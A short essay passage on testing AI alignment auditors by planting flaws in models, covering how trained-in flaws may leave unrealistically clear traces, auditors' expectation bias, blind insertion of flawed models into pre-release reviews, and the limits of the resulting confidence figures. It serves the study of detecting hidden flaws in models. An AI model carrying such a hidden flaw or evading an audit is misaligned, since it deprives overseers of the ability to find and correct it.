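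The answer would still depend on how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones. Training a flaw into a model in a few days may leave clearer traces than months of ordinary training would, which would make auditors look better than they are. The auditors also know they are in an exercise, and if they expect a flaw they will keep looking until they find one, much as some firearms examiners assumed at least one bullet had to match. A company could avoid this by occasionally slipping a flawed model into the ordinary reviews that staff or outside evaluators carry out before a release. The evaluators would have to agree to the practice in advance, and the company would have to make sure nobody released the flawed model by mistake.

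Even then, the exercise would measure only how well auditors find flaws that someone thought to plant, not how common such flaws are in real models. A 78% confidence that starts from a guess of 50% is no more reliable than that guess.
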